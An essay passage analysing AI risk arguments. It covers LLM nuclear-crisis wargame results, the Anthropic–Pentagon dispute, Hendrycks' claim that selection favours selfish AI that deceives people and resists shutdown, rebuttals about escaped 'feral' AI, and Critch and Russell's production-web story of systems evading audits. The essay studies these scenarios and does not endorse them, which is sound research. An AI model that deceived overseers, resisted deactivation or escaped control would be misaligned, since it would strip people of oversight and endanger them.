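If the rival refrains, developing the weapon reduces this state's expected loss from 0.50 to 0.40. If the rival develops it, doing the same reduces the loss from 1.29 to 1.17. Each state therefore has a reason to develop the weapon whatever the other does. But if both develop it, each has an expected loss of 1.17, more than twice the 0.50 each would have if both refrained. The balance between them is the same as before, but developing the weapon has added a 19 per cent risk of extinction.

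The result depends on how bad the states think extinction is. With the other numbers unchanged, a state that rates extinction more than 5 times as bad as defeat has no reason to develop the weapon first. Above 5.4 times, it should not develop the weapon even if its rival has it. The danger in this example comes from leaders who care too little about extinction or are too optimistic about their own weapons. General race models vary these assumptions further.

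The Cold War suggests that leaders can also knowingly accept very high risks. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But nuclear war would not necessarily have meant extinction, so we can't infer from his estimate how he would have answered the question about the weapon.

### AI in current wars and simulated crises

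By early 2026, militaries had reached the early part of the "Automated Warfare" story. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the US defence department was using the company's AI model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. He also said that partially autonomous weapons were in use in Ukraine, and distinguished them from fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved. Asking AI for advice and automating parts of a weapon are both forms of delegation, but neither amounts to automatic retaliation.

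In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 simulated crisis games. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Depending on the model, 64 to 86 per cent of its games included an action at or above the level of tactical nuclear use. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

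In Payne's simulation, something like a malfunction occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew this was an accident. This happened in both games in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, although the model had already chosen very aggressive actions. In the third case of all-out war, Google's Gemini 3 Flash chose it deliberately.

GPT-5.2 also became much more aggressive when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. The deadline was the turn on which the game ended and did not reduce the time the model had to think about each move, so the result is not evidence that shorter decision times are dangerous. Payne also noted that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effects of the deadline and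 the scenario.

A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts, and varied details such as which country the model was advising. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers, depending on the model. Actual use was rare, and the model that chose it most often did so only 1.9 per cent of the time. These models gave a single recommendation, whereas Payne's played long games against an opponent, and every game had a winner. The difference suggests that results depend heavily on how researchers set up the test.

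Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. This inconsistency, which an officer who asked only once would not notice, is a good reason not to let these models make decisions. But neither this study nor Payne's can show whether a military under pressure would let them. Payne had no human players for comparison. An earlier wargame about a conflict between the United States and China did, and Jensen and colleagues report that the models in that game could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

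### Who decides on a nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The seven include the United States and China, whose presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed the principle together in November 2024. This is some evidence against the race argument, because rivals publicly rejected the most dangerous kind of delegation without waiting for a treaty. But such a promise is easy to make in peacetime and would be much harder to keep in a crisis.

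The promise is also narrow. Petrov's job was to judge whether a warning was real, not to decide on a launch. Software could take over his job while a president kept the final decision. The president might then have a few minutes to respond to an alarm that no person had checked. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models can influence the assessments and options that reach decision-makers even if the models never make the decision.

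### Anthropic and the US defence department

In 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic publicly disputed whether a supplier could restrict the military use of its AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

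In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services. In late February, he gave Anthropic a few days to agree. Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that current AI systems were not reliable enough and the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but that the department had not accepted.

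According to the court order, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but replied that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over it. He did not cite the speed of an enemy's machines. This is evidence of competitive pressure on suppliers, since a company that insists on limits can lose its customer to one that doesn't. It is much weaker evidence that states are automating because they fear each other.

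The courts disagreed about the department's response. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a supply chain risk designation under a different law (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

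The appeals court's reasoning shows that the two sides worried about different ways an AI system could be unreliable. Amodei worried that an autonomous weapon would make mistakes. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably worry that a defence system might refuse an order, or "fail to engage", because of restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude.

### Would militaries give up control?

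Armed forces have good reasons to resist handing decisions to machines. Commanders need weapons that follow orders, and a system that reacts to false alarms could kill their own troops or start an unintended war. In February 2026, the local station WFMD reported Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department did not want to "develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". But the department would not accept a contract that ruled such weapons out. Parnell's statement isn't binding, and an "any lawful use" clause leaves the law as the only limit.

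Military leaders in the "Automated Warfare" story are already reluctant to automate, but they do so because they think caution will put them at a disadvantage. A better objection to the story is that unreliable automation is also a disadvantage. An army that deploys bad software may lose to one that waits, so competition also gives militaries a reason to test their systems properly.

Testing would probably reveal the inconsistent answers that Jensen and colleagues found, but it might not reveal a fault that appears only in a real crisis. A system could outperform officers in every exercise and still mistake an unusual event for a nuclear attack, and there are very few real cases to test it on.

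A government might also give up control deliberately. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats can be more credible when automated systems back them, because people have less control. If an enemy believes retaliation is automatic, it has less reason to hope that a frightened leader will hold back. But a more credible threat would not prevent a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues quote the remark by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, that "deterrence is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents".

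Commanders also have a personal reason to be careful, because they can be prosecuted for war crimes. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that automation would weaken this deterrent, since a commander might gain an advantage by doing less to protect civilians and then blame the deaths on a software failure. They gave no example of this happening, and a court could still hold a commander responsible for deciding to use the weapon.

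The excuse would be more convincing if nobody could establish why the system acted as it did. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude. The department conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. After an unlawful strike, investigators might be unable to tell a malfunction from a crime without both the military's records of what people had ordered and the developer's knowledge of how the model behaves.

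## Natural selection among AI systems

Companies and armed forces both keep the AI systems that serve them well and drop the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues treated the corporate and military races as cases of a more general process, natural selection, an idea they took mostly from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023). Hendrycks argued there that natural selection might become a dominant force in AI development and that it usually produces selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems would probably be selfish. This extends the arguments about the two races, which explain why people might hand control to AI systems, by addressing what those systems would be like.

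### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are enough for natural selection. They don't require genes, so they can apply to things that aren't alive.

| Condition | What it requires | How AI development meets it, according to Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Individuals differ | Many developers build different systems, and users adapt them to their own tasks |
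| Inheritance | New individuals resemble earlier ones | Developers build on old models, reuse their designs and training data, and imitate rivals |
| Differing rates of spread | Some variants spread faster than others | People adopt and copy systems that are more accurate, cheaper or harder to switch off |

Hendrycks called inheritance "retention", because an AI system doesn't have to reproduce for later systems to resemble it. The third condition doesn't require reproduction either. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) lists evaluating candidate models and choosing between them as the AI counterpart of differences in reproductive success, so a laboratory that tests five models and releases the best one is carrying out selection.

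Hendrycks pointed out that musical genres, legal systems and car designs also meet the conditions for natural selection. He thought AI was more dangerous because AI agents can act on their own and compete with people. But meeting the conditions shows only that some traits will spread, not which ones.

Hendrycks cites the Price equation as the mathematical basis for the conditions. In its simplest form, which assumes that new systems copy old ones exactly, the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and the rate of spread, divided by the average rate of spread. The average therefore rises if systems with more of the trait spread faster, and falls if they spread more slowly. If obedient systems sell better, the equation predicts more obedience, so Hendrycks needed a separate argument that selfish systems would spread faster.

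### Why selfish systems might spread

Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear, since lions without it would have more offspring. Hendrycks expected selection to work similarly among AI systems. A system with the rule "never break the law" has fewer options than one with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law", so the second system does better whenever a crime is profitable and hard to detect. Systems that are harder to switch off will also tend to last longer.

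Hendrycks thought that the usual reasons animals and people help one another would not lead AI systems to help people. Returning favours makes sense only while people have something to offer. Animals help relatives because they share genes, and AI systems would have more in common with one another than with people. Groups made up entirely of AI systems might also outperform mixed groups. Highly intelligent systems might discover moral truths, but this would protect people only if such truths exist, are good for humans and guide what the systems do.

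The point about favours applies only once AI systems no longer need people. Until then, systems that please people are more likely to be copied, and Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that people would at first select cooperative systems. They expected this to change once AI systems ran most processes and dealt mainly with one another. People would already have lost much of their control by then, so this part of the argument can explain why the loss gets worse but not how it begins. The point about breaking the law could apply much earlier.

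### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks and colleagues call a trait selfish if it expands AI systems' influence at the expense of humans, whether or not the system intends this. By this definition, a system that takes over a task and leaves people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no concept of humans. So has a chatbot so charming that its users would be outraged if anyone deleted it, or a system that helps developers build AI that is harder to understand.

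By this definition, a payroll program that replaces 20 clerks is selfish, even if it does exactly what its owners want and can be deleted at any time. If it saves money, other businesses will buy it, so selfish AI will spread. But we cannot infer from this whether AI systems will lie to their owners or resist being switched off.

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that AI systems that deceive people, harm them and prevent their own deactivation could end up controlling major companies and infrastructure. This behavior is much closer to selfishness in the everyday sense, and the spread of payroll programs is not evidence for it. The argument therefore looks stronger than it is to readers who don't notice that its examples range from automation to deception.

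The broad definition is still somewhat useful for understanding slow failure, because people could lose control to systems that never resist them. But the argument about competition between companies already covers that possibility without evolutionary theory. The theory could add a reason to expect deception or resistance that nobody asked for, but only if those traits help a system spread.

### How a small advantage grows

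Suppose systems with strict constraints have 90 per cent of the market and less constrained ones have 10 per cent. In each period, the growth factor of the less constrained systems is 10 per cent larger, so if the number of constrained systems doubles, the number of less constrained ones is multiplied by 2.2. The ratio of less constrained to constrained systems starts at 1/9 and is multiplied by 1.1 each period. The shares are equal when 1.1ⁿ = 9, so n = ln 9 / ln 1.1, or about 23 periods.

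| Periods | Constrained systems | Less constrained systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 78% | 22% |
| 23 | 50% | 50% |
| 46 | 10% | 90% |

Constrained systems can become a smaller share of all AI systems even if no developer loosens their constraints. Their number could grow, as long as the number of other systems grows faster.

The result is sensitive to the size of the advantage. If constrained systems grew by 20 per cent per period and less constrained ones by 22 per cent, the latter could also be described as growing "10 per cent faster", but the shares would take about 133 periods to become equal.

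Suppose regulation removes the advantage after 10 periods. The less constrained systems stop gaining share but keep their 22 per cent of the market. To reduce that share, regulators would have to put them at a disadvantage. If constrained systems then spread 10 per cent faster, the original shares would return after another 10 periods.

Regulation that only reduces the advantage of less constrained systems delays their spread. With a 1 per cent advantage from the start, they would need about 221 periods to reach half the market. If a period is a month, that is more than 18 years instead of about two.

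Regulators could find it difficult to remove the advantage, and doing so could require large fines. If an illegal shortcut earns a company $1 million and has a 5 per cent chance of being detected, the fine has to be $20 million to cancel the expected gain. If AI systems become better at hiding what they do and the chance of detection falls to 1 per cent, the fine has to be $100 million.

### Wild animals or domesticated ones

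The main objection to Hendrycks is that less constrained systems may have no advantage. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but pointed out that dog breeding does too. People have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient, and when a dog attacks a human, they often kill it or prevent it from breeding. Selection has made these animals less aggressive because people controlled it.

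Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich considered AI systems domesticated by that standard, since developers decide which systems to build, copy and release. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models. Boudry and Friederich argued that Hendrycks relied on two different meanings of natural selection. He used Lewontin's broad definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, but he based his prediction of selfishness on blind selection, in which nobody is choosing.

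This objection shows that the prediction doesn't follow from the three conditions, but it doesn't show that AI will be safe. Boudry and Friederich themselves said that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have also bred fighting dogs and an army might select the most lethal AI.

Developers also can't select against behaviour they don't see. Boudry and Friederich quoted Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters", and this limit is serious if an AI system behaves well only during tests. They replied that a system which hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is true, but flawed training could produce the selfishness, and selection could then spread it because the system passes the tests. Boudry and Friederich doubted that hidden selfishness could build up over many generations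 without developers noticing and responding.

They also thought AI development was less Darwinian than evolution in nature, partly because developers borrow freely from rivals and sometimes redesign systems from scratch. Borrowing doesn't necessarily make AI safer, though. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to the way bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from other lineages, without waiting for the right mutations.

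### Competition and the people who choose

Hendrycks anticipated the domestication objection in his appendix. He argued that the people who choose AI systems have less freedom than they seem to, because they must choose whatever keeps them competitive. He saw little point in distinguishing such choices from natural selection. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the example of OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015 but adopted a "capped-profit" structure in 2019 to raise money and keep up with rivals. Some of its safety-focused employees left to found Anthropic, which later decided it had to sell products too.

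These examples show that competition changed what the companies did, but not that either company chose more deceptive models. The reply works only if selfish systems are also more competitive. If customers want honest AI that does what they ask, competition could force a reluctant developer to provide it.

Boudry and Friederich cited aviation as an industry that became safer while companies competed. Airlines that neglect safety can lose passengers, and regulators impose standards. Hendrycks himself used aviation to argue for regulation, noting that deaths in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years.

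But airline passengers have an unusually strong reason to care about safety, because they are on the plane. A company whose AI deceives a regulator may benefit while the deception harms other people. Market demand therefore protects an AI system's users better than it protects everyone else. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledged that regulating AI could be harder than regulating aviation or nuclear power, because AI has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works.

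### Selection without human control

Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in a 2026 paper, which The Living Library summarises in *Evolvable AI*. People set the goals and control reproduction in their "breeder" scenarios, while selection in their "ecosystem" scenarios happens in an open environment without that control.

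Selection without human goals has already produced software that behaves selfishly, at least in the biological sense. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes Tierra, a simulation in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, and even parasites of parasites. But Tierra's programs ran in a closed environment and didn't have to please customers, so they are not evidence about selection in a market.

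The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to current AI development. It takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests the result. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry thought such methods were moving towards an ecosystem. Boudry replied that people had chosen the coding tests that largely determine which agents produce offspring. He was right that this is still breeding, but an agent that is harder to control may still score well on a coding test.

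Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also objected that people other than developers do some of the selecting. When anyone can copy and modify a model, some users will select for virality or the ability to evade filters. Boudry compared this to thousands of medieval farmers breeding crops without a central plan. He added that people with different preferences would breed different kinds of AI, making it less likely that one selfish type would take over.

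That answers the claim that selection would be blind, but people can still breed harmful things. Boudry himself draws a comparison with tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be addictive. An AI system designed to make people dependent could contribute to slow failure even if people chose every version of it.

Another of their objections was that people breed livestock for traits like milk yield but breed AI for intelligence, which could make AI harder to control. Boudry answered that chess programs have become far better than grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about more general systems because, as he and Friederich had written, a chess program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world.

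If AI systems escaped, attempts to remove them could make the survivors harder to remove, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Boudry accepted this but expected a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI systems helping the defenders. He thought the escaped systems could plausibly win permanently only if they improved themselves too fast for anyone to respond.

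By mid-2026 the disagreement was mostly about how close this danger was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appealed to the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is not a reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argued that regulators would need measurable thresholds to tell when a group of AI agents had become dangerously capable of evolving.

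It appears that no one has yet directly tested whether selfish AI systems outcompete others in a market. *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) describes Spore.fun as an experiment in AI evolution. An agent on Spore.fun can produce two "children" once its market valuation reaches a threshold. This shows that people can make an AI system's reproduction depend on market success, but an agent's valuation could rise because it is useful, entertaining or fashionable rather than because it is selfish. A better test would give otherwise identical agents stricter or looser constraints, let customers choose between them, and measure which ones spread under different levels of enforcement.

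## Harm for which no one is responsible

Competition and selection can explain why dangerous AI systems spread, but not who should have prevented the harm. Critch and Russell (2023) built their taxonomy, *TASRA* ("a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI"), around that question.

Critch and Russell used "societal-scale" to describe harm to a whole society, or to individuals if it is widespread enough. Like Critch and Krueger, they thought such harm could come from many systems interacting as well as from a single misaligned one. They added that it could also come from people misusing systems that work as intended.

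### Five questions and six types

The taxonomy is a decision tree with five yes-or-no questions. Anyone classifying a harm answers them in order and stops at the first "no".

| Question | Type if the answer is no | Example from Critch and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | Trading algorithms from many companies cause the 2010 flash crash |
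| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech, made to test a filter, leaks onto the internet |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant gradually makes its users distrust each other |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable product despite warnings from its staff |
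| Are they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation | Criminals make delivery drones carry explosives |

If the answer to all five questions is yes, the harm is type 6, state weaponisation.

Critch and Russell called the tree exhaustive, meaning that it has a place for every societal-scale harm from AI. They borrowed the method from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from a failure they want to avoid and divide its possible causes until they have covered them all. The tree is exhaustive because each question in it has only two possible answers. They acknowledged that this is easy to achieve. Sorting disasters by whether they happened on a prime-numbered day of the month would also be exhaustive, but useless. Critch and Russell chose to sort harms by accountability because it might help people decide where to look for new risks and which policies to try.

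Diffusion of responsibility comes first in Critch and Russell's taxonomy, as type 1, because the later questions are about what the creators expected or intended. Those questions have no clear answer if a dozen unconnected companies built the technology with different plans. Critch and Russell criticised Yampolskiy's older taxonomy for assuming that a system's creators share one intention. They described type 1 as a "hedge" in case the other five types left something out.

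The boundary of type 1 is not entirely clear. The question in the tree is about who created the technology, but the description of type 1 covers its "creation or use". The difference matters when one company makes a product that thousands of others use. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm might have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. The algorithm has a unified creator, so it doesn't belong in type 1 according to the question, but it might fit the description because many landlords used it. A government would have reason to focus on the developer under the first reading and on the landlords under the second.

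A harm can also change type without any change in the software. If a company launches a product in good faith and it causes harm, that harm is type 3. If its managers learn of this and carry on, the harm becomes type 4. The tree is useful here because it shows when a company can no longer plead ignorance.

### A prediction that makes itself true

Critch and Russell illustrated type 1 with two invented stories. In the shorter one, scientists release a free algorithm that answers questions about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to reject applicants who are likely to be arrested within a year. Some innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and more of them turn to theft to meet basic needs. Police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more unemployed people. News of the arrests then becomes data for the algorithm. Courts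 try to ban it but struggle to make a case against using public information.

The algorithm in this story predicts arrests, as its makers intended, so the harm does not require a misaligned system. The predictions come true partly because people act on them, and each employer can correctly say that rejecting one applicant did not create the cycle. The story shows that diffusion of responsibility can cause serious injustice, but only to part of the population. Critch and Russell claimed that all of humanity could lose power in a similar way, and their longer story describes how.

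### The production web

Critch first told the "Production Web" story in 2021. It begins with a published algorithm that combines language and planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, and managers find that the software can do almost all of their job. One company develops a version that can do engineering, including improving the management assistant. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people.

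At first, goods become cheaper, quality of life improves in almost every country, and most people who lose their jobs receive generous severance pay. Companies that keep their human workers can't compete, and eventually almost every company either automates fully or shuts down.

Automated companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and freight then begin trading mostly with one another and with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. They form a production web that needs no outside input. Auditors learn little because the companies leave few records that a person could read. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time everyone is sure that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for their basic needs and can't stop them. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Humanity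 either dies out or, at best, manages a shutdown that leads to decades of hardship and possibly famine.

Critch and Russell summarised the story in four steps:

1. AI spreads while it is helping its users.
2. Companies gradually hand control to AI, because automation makes them faster and because automated companies prefer to deal with other automated companies.
3. People can't agree on when, or how much, to slow down.
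4. Once the companies form a closed loop, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect people, and they eventually become harmful.

The preference for automated trading partners adds to the corporate argument made by Hendrycks and colleagues, because a company that keeps human negotiators slows down everyone who deals with it as well as itself. It could therefore lose suppliers and customers even if its products were good.

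Agreement is difficult in the story because the danger appears late. For years, anyone who proposed slowing down would be asking people to give up cheap goods and rising living standards to prevent a harm that nobody could yet see. This makes the third step fairly plausible, but it also means that people had good reasons for much of what they did.

Critch and Russell supported the idea of a closed loop with several comparisons. Algal blooms live on sunlight and materials from the sea, without human involvement, and sometimes poison swimmers as a side effect. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees. The fossil fuel industry is hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because of oil companies' political influence. This last comparison is the closest to the story, but people own and run oil companies and buy what they sell,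 so it shows that an industry can be hard to stop but not that one could operate without people.

### Whether the story needs misaligned objectives

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because companies that no longer need workers or customers could still have owners. A pension fund doesn't need its pensioners, but it pays them because that is its purpose. If AI systems ran companies as the shareholders wanted, they would keep paying dividends and would not use up the oxygen shareholders breathe.

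The catastrophe happens because the systems have other objectives. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* contains the original version of the story, in which each company's objective was roughly to maximise production. Critch and Russell changed this to a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status, which the systems learned by imitating human business leaders. The change makes the story more believable, since companies might well train software this way. It also suggests how the mistake could go unnoticed. When human leaders pursued growth, their companies usually had to provide something people wanted. A system that copied them could learn to value growth itself, and nobody would see the difference until growth no longer depended on people.

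Competition might conceivably produce the same result with obedient systems, by eliminating companies that spend money on their owners, but this would be slow. Suppose most companies reinvest all their profits, while one pays 5 per cent of its profits to its owners and so grows 5 per cent more slowly than its rivals. By the time the rivals have grown 1,000-fold, it will have grown about 700-fold, leaving it smaller relative to them but still very large.

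Human supervision could slow the company's growth much more than paying dividends would. If waiting for people to review decisions reduced its growth rate by a fifth, the company would have grown only about 250-fold in the same time. Competition is therefore more likely to eliminate supervision than dividends. This could make misalignment more damaging. A small error in a system's objectives might do little damage while a board reviews the system's decisions every month, but a great deal once the board stops reviewing them to keep pace with rivals.

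The companies could cause great harm even without misaligned objectives. Critch and Russell compared type 1 to a tragedy of the commons, in which each party gains from using a shared resource and everyone bears the damage. Obedient systems could pollute rivers because their owners profit and other people live downstream. They could also leave people who own nothing with no income. Human extinction is much harder to explain this way, because it would kill the owners too. Systems that served the owners could be expected to warn them of the danger, which would give them every reason to press for limits.

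### Slow failure when one company is responsible

Critch and Russell's stories about other types show that slow failure doesn't require diffuse responsibility. In "The Corrupt Mediator", a type 3 story, one company sells software that helps large institutions negotiate. Neighbouring governments use it to work out laws and treaties. The software learns to increase its own use, because the company treats frequent use as a sign of good performance. It settles short-term disputes, which pleases officials, while making the governments' agreements more and more complicated. The governments come to depend on it for foreign affairs. Trade relations slowly decline, no country can negotiate its way out, and wars become more frequent.

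Everyone in this story knows which company made the software, but that doesn't help, because the officials who use it are satisfied and the decline in trade could have many other causes. Even a government that discovered the problem would have trouble acting on it, since it would have to manage dozens of treaties that its own diplomats no longer understood.

The type 4 story involves A/B testing, in which a company tries different versions of a product on its users and keeps whichever performs better. A company called X-corp automates this process to gain more users. The system does this by getting users to create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain that nobody is checking whether the product benefits its users, but the strategy is profitable and it never seems a convenient time to change it. One of them arranges an outside audit. The auditors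 can't understand the testing system, no law requires X-corp to make it understandable, and they find no fault.

X-corp had been warned and could have stopped at any time. Its story is the paper's clearest evidence that having a responsible party is not enough to prevent harm, though as fiction it can't show how often companies behave this way.

### Four reasons why nobody answers for a harm

Philosophers had been discussing a narrower version of this problem for almost 20 years. Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that people can't predict the behaviour of machines that keep learning, and so can't be morally responsible or liable for it. He concluded that society would have to either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the gap.

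In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) replied that unpredictable machines are only one source of the problem and that blame is only one kind of responsibility. People also have duties to explain their actions to one another, to explain public decisions to citizens, and to prevent harm. AI can interfere with each of these duties. A doctor who relies on an opaque system may be unable to explain her diagnosis to a patient, even if the diagnosis is right and nobody is to blame.

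The stories and the philosophical literature contain at least four reasons why holding someone to account fails, and these call for different responses.

Sometimes a harm has no single cause. Philosophers call this "the problem of many hands", and it is older than AI and also occurs in large bureaucracies and corporations. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a partly automated car. A crash could involve the driver, the manufacturer, two software developers, data from thousands of other drivers, and the agencies that set standards, manage traffic and license drivers. Each may have contributed a little. But society can often prevent such harm without deciding who caused it. Critch and Russell mention lead in food, which can damage mental health through amounts too small to notice in any one meal. Food safety rules can limit the lead in every product without requiring proof of which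 meal caused the damage.

In other cases nobody foresaw the harm. One of Critch and Russell's type 2 stories is about a chatbot that advises people on stress. In a six-month trial, users almost never regret using it. The developers then release it for free, and more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. It often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. When whole groups of friends get this advice at once, they take it much more seriously and leave their jobs or colleges together. This didn't show up in the trial because it didn't include groups of friends.

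Lack of foresight is a weaker excuse than Matthias suggested. A developer who cannot predict what a learning system will do may still be able to predict that it will do something unexpected. Chan and colleagues insisted that calling a system an agent does not reduce people's responsibility. They pointed out that an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. By the same reasoning, a company could be at fault for giving an unpredictable system an important job, whatever the system then did.

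A third possibility is that someone is at fault and nobody can prove it, as at X-corp. This problem is likely to grow as AI systems do more by themselves. Chan and colleagues identified four characteristics that make a system more "agentic":

- People give it a goal without specifying how to achieve it.
- Its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- It behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable objective.
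- It makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

Someone who asks an agent for a finished literature review can't explain why each paper was chosen, as they could if they had picked the papers themselves with a search engine. Long-term planning by an agent makes investigation even harder because, as Chan and colleagues noted, examining a single decision probably won't reveal the reasons for a series of decisions. For example, an auditor might check 1,000 of X-corp's design changes one by one and find each harmless.

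Finally, people may know what is wrong and who is doing it but lack the power to stop it. In one version of the 2021 story, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them. Company boards face a milder form of this problem much earlier. A board could close its own company, but competitors would take over its business and the web would continue to grow.

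All four apply to the production web, but not at the same time. Many companies contribute from the beginning, and for years nobody foresees the harm. Evidence becomes hard to get as the companies stop keeping readable records. People lose the power to intervene only after this, so for a time they could still act if they understood what was happening.

### Does missing accountability cause the harm?

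Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued that people who design and run AI systems have less incentive to be careful if they can legitimately avoid blame. Critch and Russell also suggested that harm might sometimes occur "as a result of the absence of responsibility". On this view, some companies in the production web would have automated more cautiously if they had expected to be held responsible for the consequences.

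But the companies wanted to automate because it was profitable and their rivals were doing it, not because no one was accountable. Accountability could have restrained them, and the story shows why it was missing. In most of these stories, missing accountability is therefore a risk factor. Competition or a badly chosen objective produces the harm, and the lack of accountability makes that harm more likely and harder to correct.

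Self-government is an exception, because there the lack of accountability is part of the harm. Chan and colleagues cite the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that political authority is legitimate only if people can know why it makes its decisions, because consent means little without that knowledge. Suppose an AI system set tax policy well, but nobody could explain its choices. Citizens might be richer and still have lost the ability to judge how they are governed.

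Chan and colleagues also thought people could gradually lose power because each group that delegates to AI finds the collective risk too small to worry about. They didn't think this was inevitable, since it would result from human decisions.

### Would liability have stopped the production web?

Suppose 100 companies would each gain $10 million by automating fully, but society would lose $5 billion if more than 60 did so. Without liability for that loss, all 100 would automate.

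A court might then ask of each company whether the loss would have happened without it. The answer is always yes, because the other 99 would have been more than enough to cause it. If a company were liable only when the answer was no, the court would have to let all 100 off, even though together they gained $1 billion and did $5 billion in damage.

Suppose the law instead divides the loss equally among the companies that automated. If all 100 did, each owes $50 million, five times what it gained. If 60 companies had already automated, the next one would trigger the loss and owe about $82 million, so it would have a strong reason not to automate. In this example, making each company liable for a share stops the process, and nobody has to identify a single culprit.

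Liability works only if companies foresee the bill and expect to pay it. Slow failure makes both less likely. If the loss arrives 20 years later, a company that discounts future costs at 10 per cent a year will treat a $50 million bill as about $7.4 million today, which is less than its gain. A 15 per cent chance that anyone could prove the case would similarly reduce the expected bill to $7.5 million. And because a company can't pay more than it owns, the threat of a bill larger than that doesn't deter it any further.

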